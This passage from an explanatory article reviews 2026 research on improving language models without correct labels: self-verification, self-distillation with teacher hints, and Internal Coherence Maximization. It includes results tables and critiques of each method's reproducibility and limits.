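| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The smallest model's science score rose from 16.7% to 26.4% on a test with four options per question, so the gain only brought it to about the level of guessing.

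The models received no correct answers during training, so their improvement must have come mainly from abilities they already had. A model can be better at spotting a wrong solution than at avoiding one, and training on the accepted solutions transfers some of that judgement to its answers. A comparison on the 2026 AIME supports this explanation. The original 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.3%. Using the same checks while answering, it reached 68.0% but needed up to 168 calls to the model per problem. The trained model scored 69.3% with one call per problem. Correct answers still played a small part, because Lee and Liang used other benchmarks to choose which saved version of each model to test.

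Asking only whether a solution was correct, with the same number of solutions and repetitions, reduced the gain in mathematics from 8.4 points to 4.9. Repeated judgements help only when their mistakes differ. A wrong solution with an independent 50% chance of passing each judgement would pass all 15 about once in 33,000 attempts, but one that results from a systematic error in the model could pass every time. Lee and Liang warn that training on such solutions can reinforce the model's systematic errors and make it more confident in them.

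### A teacher that has seen the solution

A verifier's verdict gives little information about where an attempt went wrong. Self-distillation with privileged information is meant to use richer feedback. It works like on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given a correct solution or an error message.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n and receives the feedback "Don't include n." When the teacher is given the function and this feedback, its predictions differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. The student therefore learns which part to change, whereas a failed test would penalize the whole function.

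An ideal teacher would multiply the student's probability of every right answer by the same factor and then rescale. With a factor of nine, a student that is right 30% of the time would have a teacher that is right 79% of the time, the same as with the check above. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a single problem, a small step towards this ideal teacher goes in the same direction as reinforcement learning. A real teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, so experiments have to show how close it comes to the ideal.

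The first results, which Hübotter and colleagues reported in January 2026, were promising. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench v6 from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that reinforces attempts scoring above the average for their problem, reached 41.2%, which their method matched with a quarter as many attempts. The student also became more accurate than the initial teacher, which is possible because the teacher improves along with the student.

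However, the final evaluation used the same 131 problems as training. Hübotter and colleagues gave the model feedback from a random half of each problem's tests and then scored it on the full set. A model could do well by learning to solve those particular problems.

### The October re-examination

Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

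| Model | Self-distillation, training problems with new tests | Self-distillation, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The feedback clearly contained information, since the models' programs passed tests that training had not used. But the models learned about the training problems without getting better at programming in general. The smaller changes are uncertain because half of the benchmark is only about 65 problems, but GRPO did better on new problems with all three models.

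The results are compatible with the original results of Hübotter and colleagues, who trained for about 80 steps. Self-distillation was ahead on the training problems after 80 steps here too. GRPO overtook it on the two Qwen models after about 160 steps.

The same pattern appeared in science. Self-distillation and GRPO reached similar accuracy on the subject used for training. But self-distillation on any one of four sciences lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with their method than with GRPO, but they measured it on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following. *Denser ≠ Better* found much more forgetting with self-distillation when models train on one task after another.

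Adhinarta and colleagues also measured whether the first training step points in a direction that would raise scores on new problems. In programming, self-distillation's first step was less aligned with that direction than GRPO's on all three models. The measure has limits, because in mathematics it was negative for every version of self-distillation on the Qwen models, including some that later improved the model's scores considerably.

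### Whether the hint matters

Those improvements in mathematics have another explanation. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering ("thinking") or answer directly. In the original experiments, the teacher had thinking switched on and also saw the solution. Adhinarta and colleagues separated these two advantages. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter student's average score on three competitions, with its own thinking switched off. The student scored 19.3% before training.

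| What the teacher saw | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The gain came from the teacher's thinking mode. Giving the teacher the right solution helped no more than giving it an unrelated one. The students learned to reason at length even with thinking switched off. Many wrote out their reasoning, added the marker that ends a thinking section, and then gave a clean solution. The model could already reason this way, since it scored 63.1% with thinking on before any training. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) likewise found that gains remained when unrelated problems and solutions replaced the real ones.

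*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, Meta, 2026) examines where the hint's information gets lost. On problems that the models had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, teachers were right 41–64% of the time with the solution and at most 3% without it. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, they noticed only 13–26% of errors, even with the solution. A teacher can apparently reach the right answer by following the solution without working out where the student went wrong. Students of teachers that saw only the problem again did better, by 15 points at 4 billion parameters and 9 at 8 billion.

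A hint can also do harm in ways other than suppressing the student's uncertainty. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that the method degrades thinking models on long reasoning.

The best evidence that hints can help comes from teachers given a stronger model's solutions. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave 4-billion-parameter teachers solutions written by a 35-billion-parameter expert. On mathematics problems with images, students gained 3.7 points when the expert's answers were correct and 3.0 when they were wrong. They gained only 1.0 when the hints were the model's own correct solutions. The improvement was largest on problems that the expert could solve and the student could not, so some of the information probably came from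 the expert.

Wrong solutions helped because most of their steps pointed the student in nearly the same direction as correct ones. They were probably nearly correct, since the expert had also solved each of those problems correctly at least once. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same wrong solutions did teach the student some of their mistakes. On the problems that only the expert could solve, this fine-tuning gained 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 from correct solutions.

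Radevski and colleagues measured how strongly unrelated hints would move a student, though they did not train one with such hints. An unrelated solution produced about a quarter of the usual training signal on problems with images and about half on text problems. This suggests that much of the signal on text problems came from the teacher's prompt and thinking mode.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested only the two early versions of the method, and newer ones may use hints better. In *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with an advantage-based version scored 35.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 22.3% with GRPO and 15.6% with ordinary self-distillation. That comparison alone does not show how much the solution contributed.

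### Labels that agree with one another

If a model already understands a concept, it might be possible to find the right labels without a check or a hint. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. Ordinary training changes a model to fit its labels. ICM keeps the model fixed and changes the labels until they fit the model, using the score

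α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Apart from the factor α, the first term is the total cross-entropy with its sign reversed. It is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all follow one idea. Labelling every statement "true" would also be easy to predict, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum true. The search works as follows:

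1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The model then trains on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model trained on other labels.

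| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are correct answers except in the third row, where each label is one person's opinion. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

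ICM cannot find a concept that is not already salient to the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing given to the model indicated this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

In a control experiment, labels with randomly placed errors were less useful than ICM's labels, although they were equally accurate. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that random errors do less harm than predictable ones, but the experiment put the labels in the model's prompt, which holds too few examples to average out random errors. ICM's mistakes were also ones the model was already inclined to make.

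### Simpler methods and leaked labels

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, one of whom helped create ICM, questioned how much of this success was due to ICM. On two of the tasks, they nearly matched training on correct labels by taking the model's first guesses and removing contradictions. With more than ten times as many examples, correct labels added about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly stopped improving or collapsed. Correct labels evidently contain information that these methods could not draw out of the model.

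They also had trouble reproducing ICM's results. When they ran the published code on the task of choosing the better answer, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished.

On the misconceptions task, the rule against contradictions leaked information about the true labels, because it required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their true labels matched. Suppose a question has four wrong answers and the model recognises only one as wrong. The rule then makes it label the other three "false" as well. ICM's result on this task may therefore depend partly on true labels, even though the algorithm was never given them directly.

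### Three difficulties for unsupervised methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are too easy. They tested methods that learn from a simpler, labelled task and several that use no labels, including one that had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with less compute.

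*Another idea may be more prominent than truth.* When mathematics problems included a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt was a question about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

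*The examples may be nearly all of one kind.* Canavan and colleagues tested methods for ranking malicious computer commands above safe ones. A chance ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method without labels scored above 0.75. A method that had learned from labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

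*Some questions have no right answer.* Methods that judged mathematics well were about as confident on political opinions, where they should have been unsure.

Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues used true labels even for the probes trained without labels, to decide which of two opposite groups was the true one.

ICM could also settle on people's mistaken beliefs, much as the human simulator does, because those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful when developers have no true labels to test them against.
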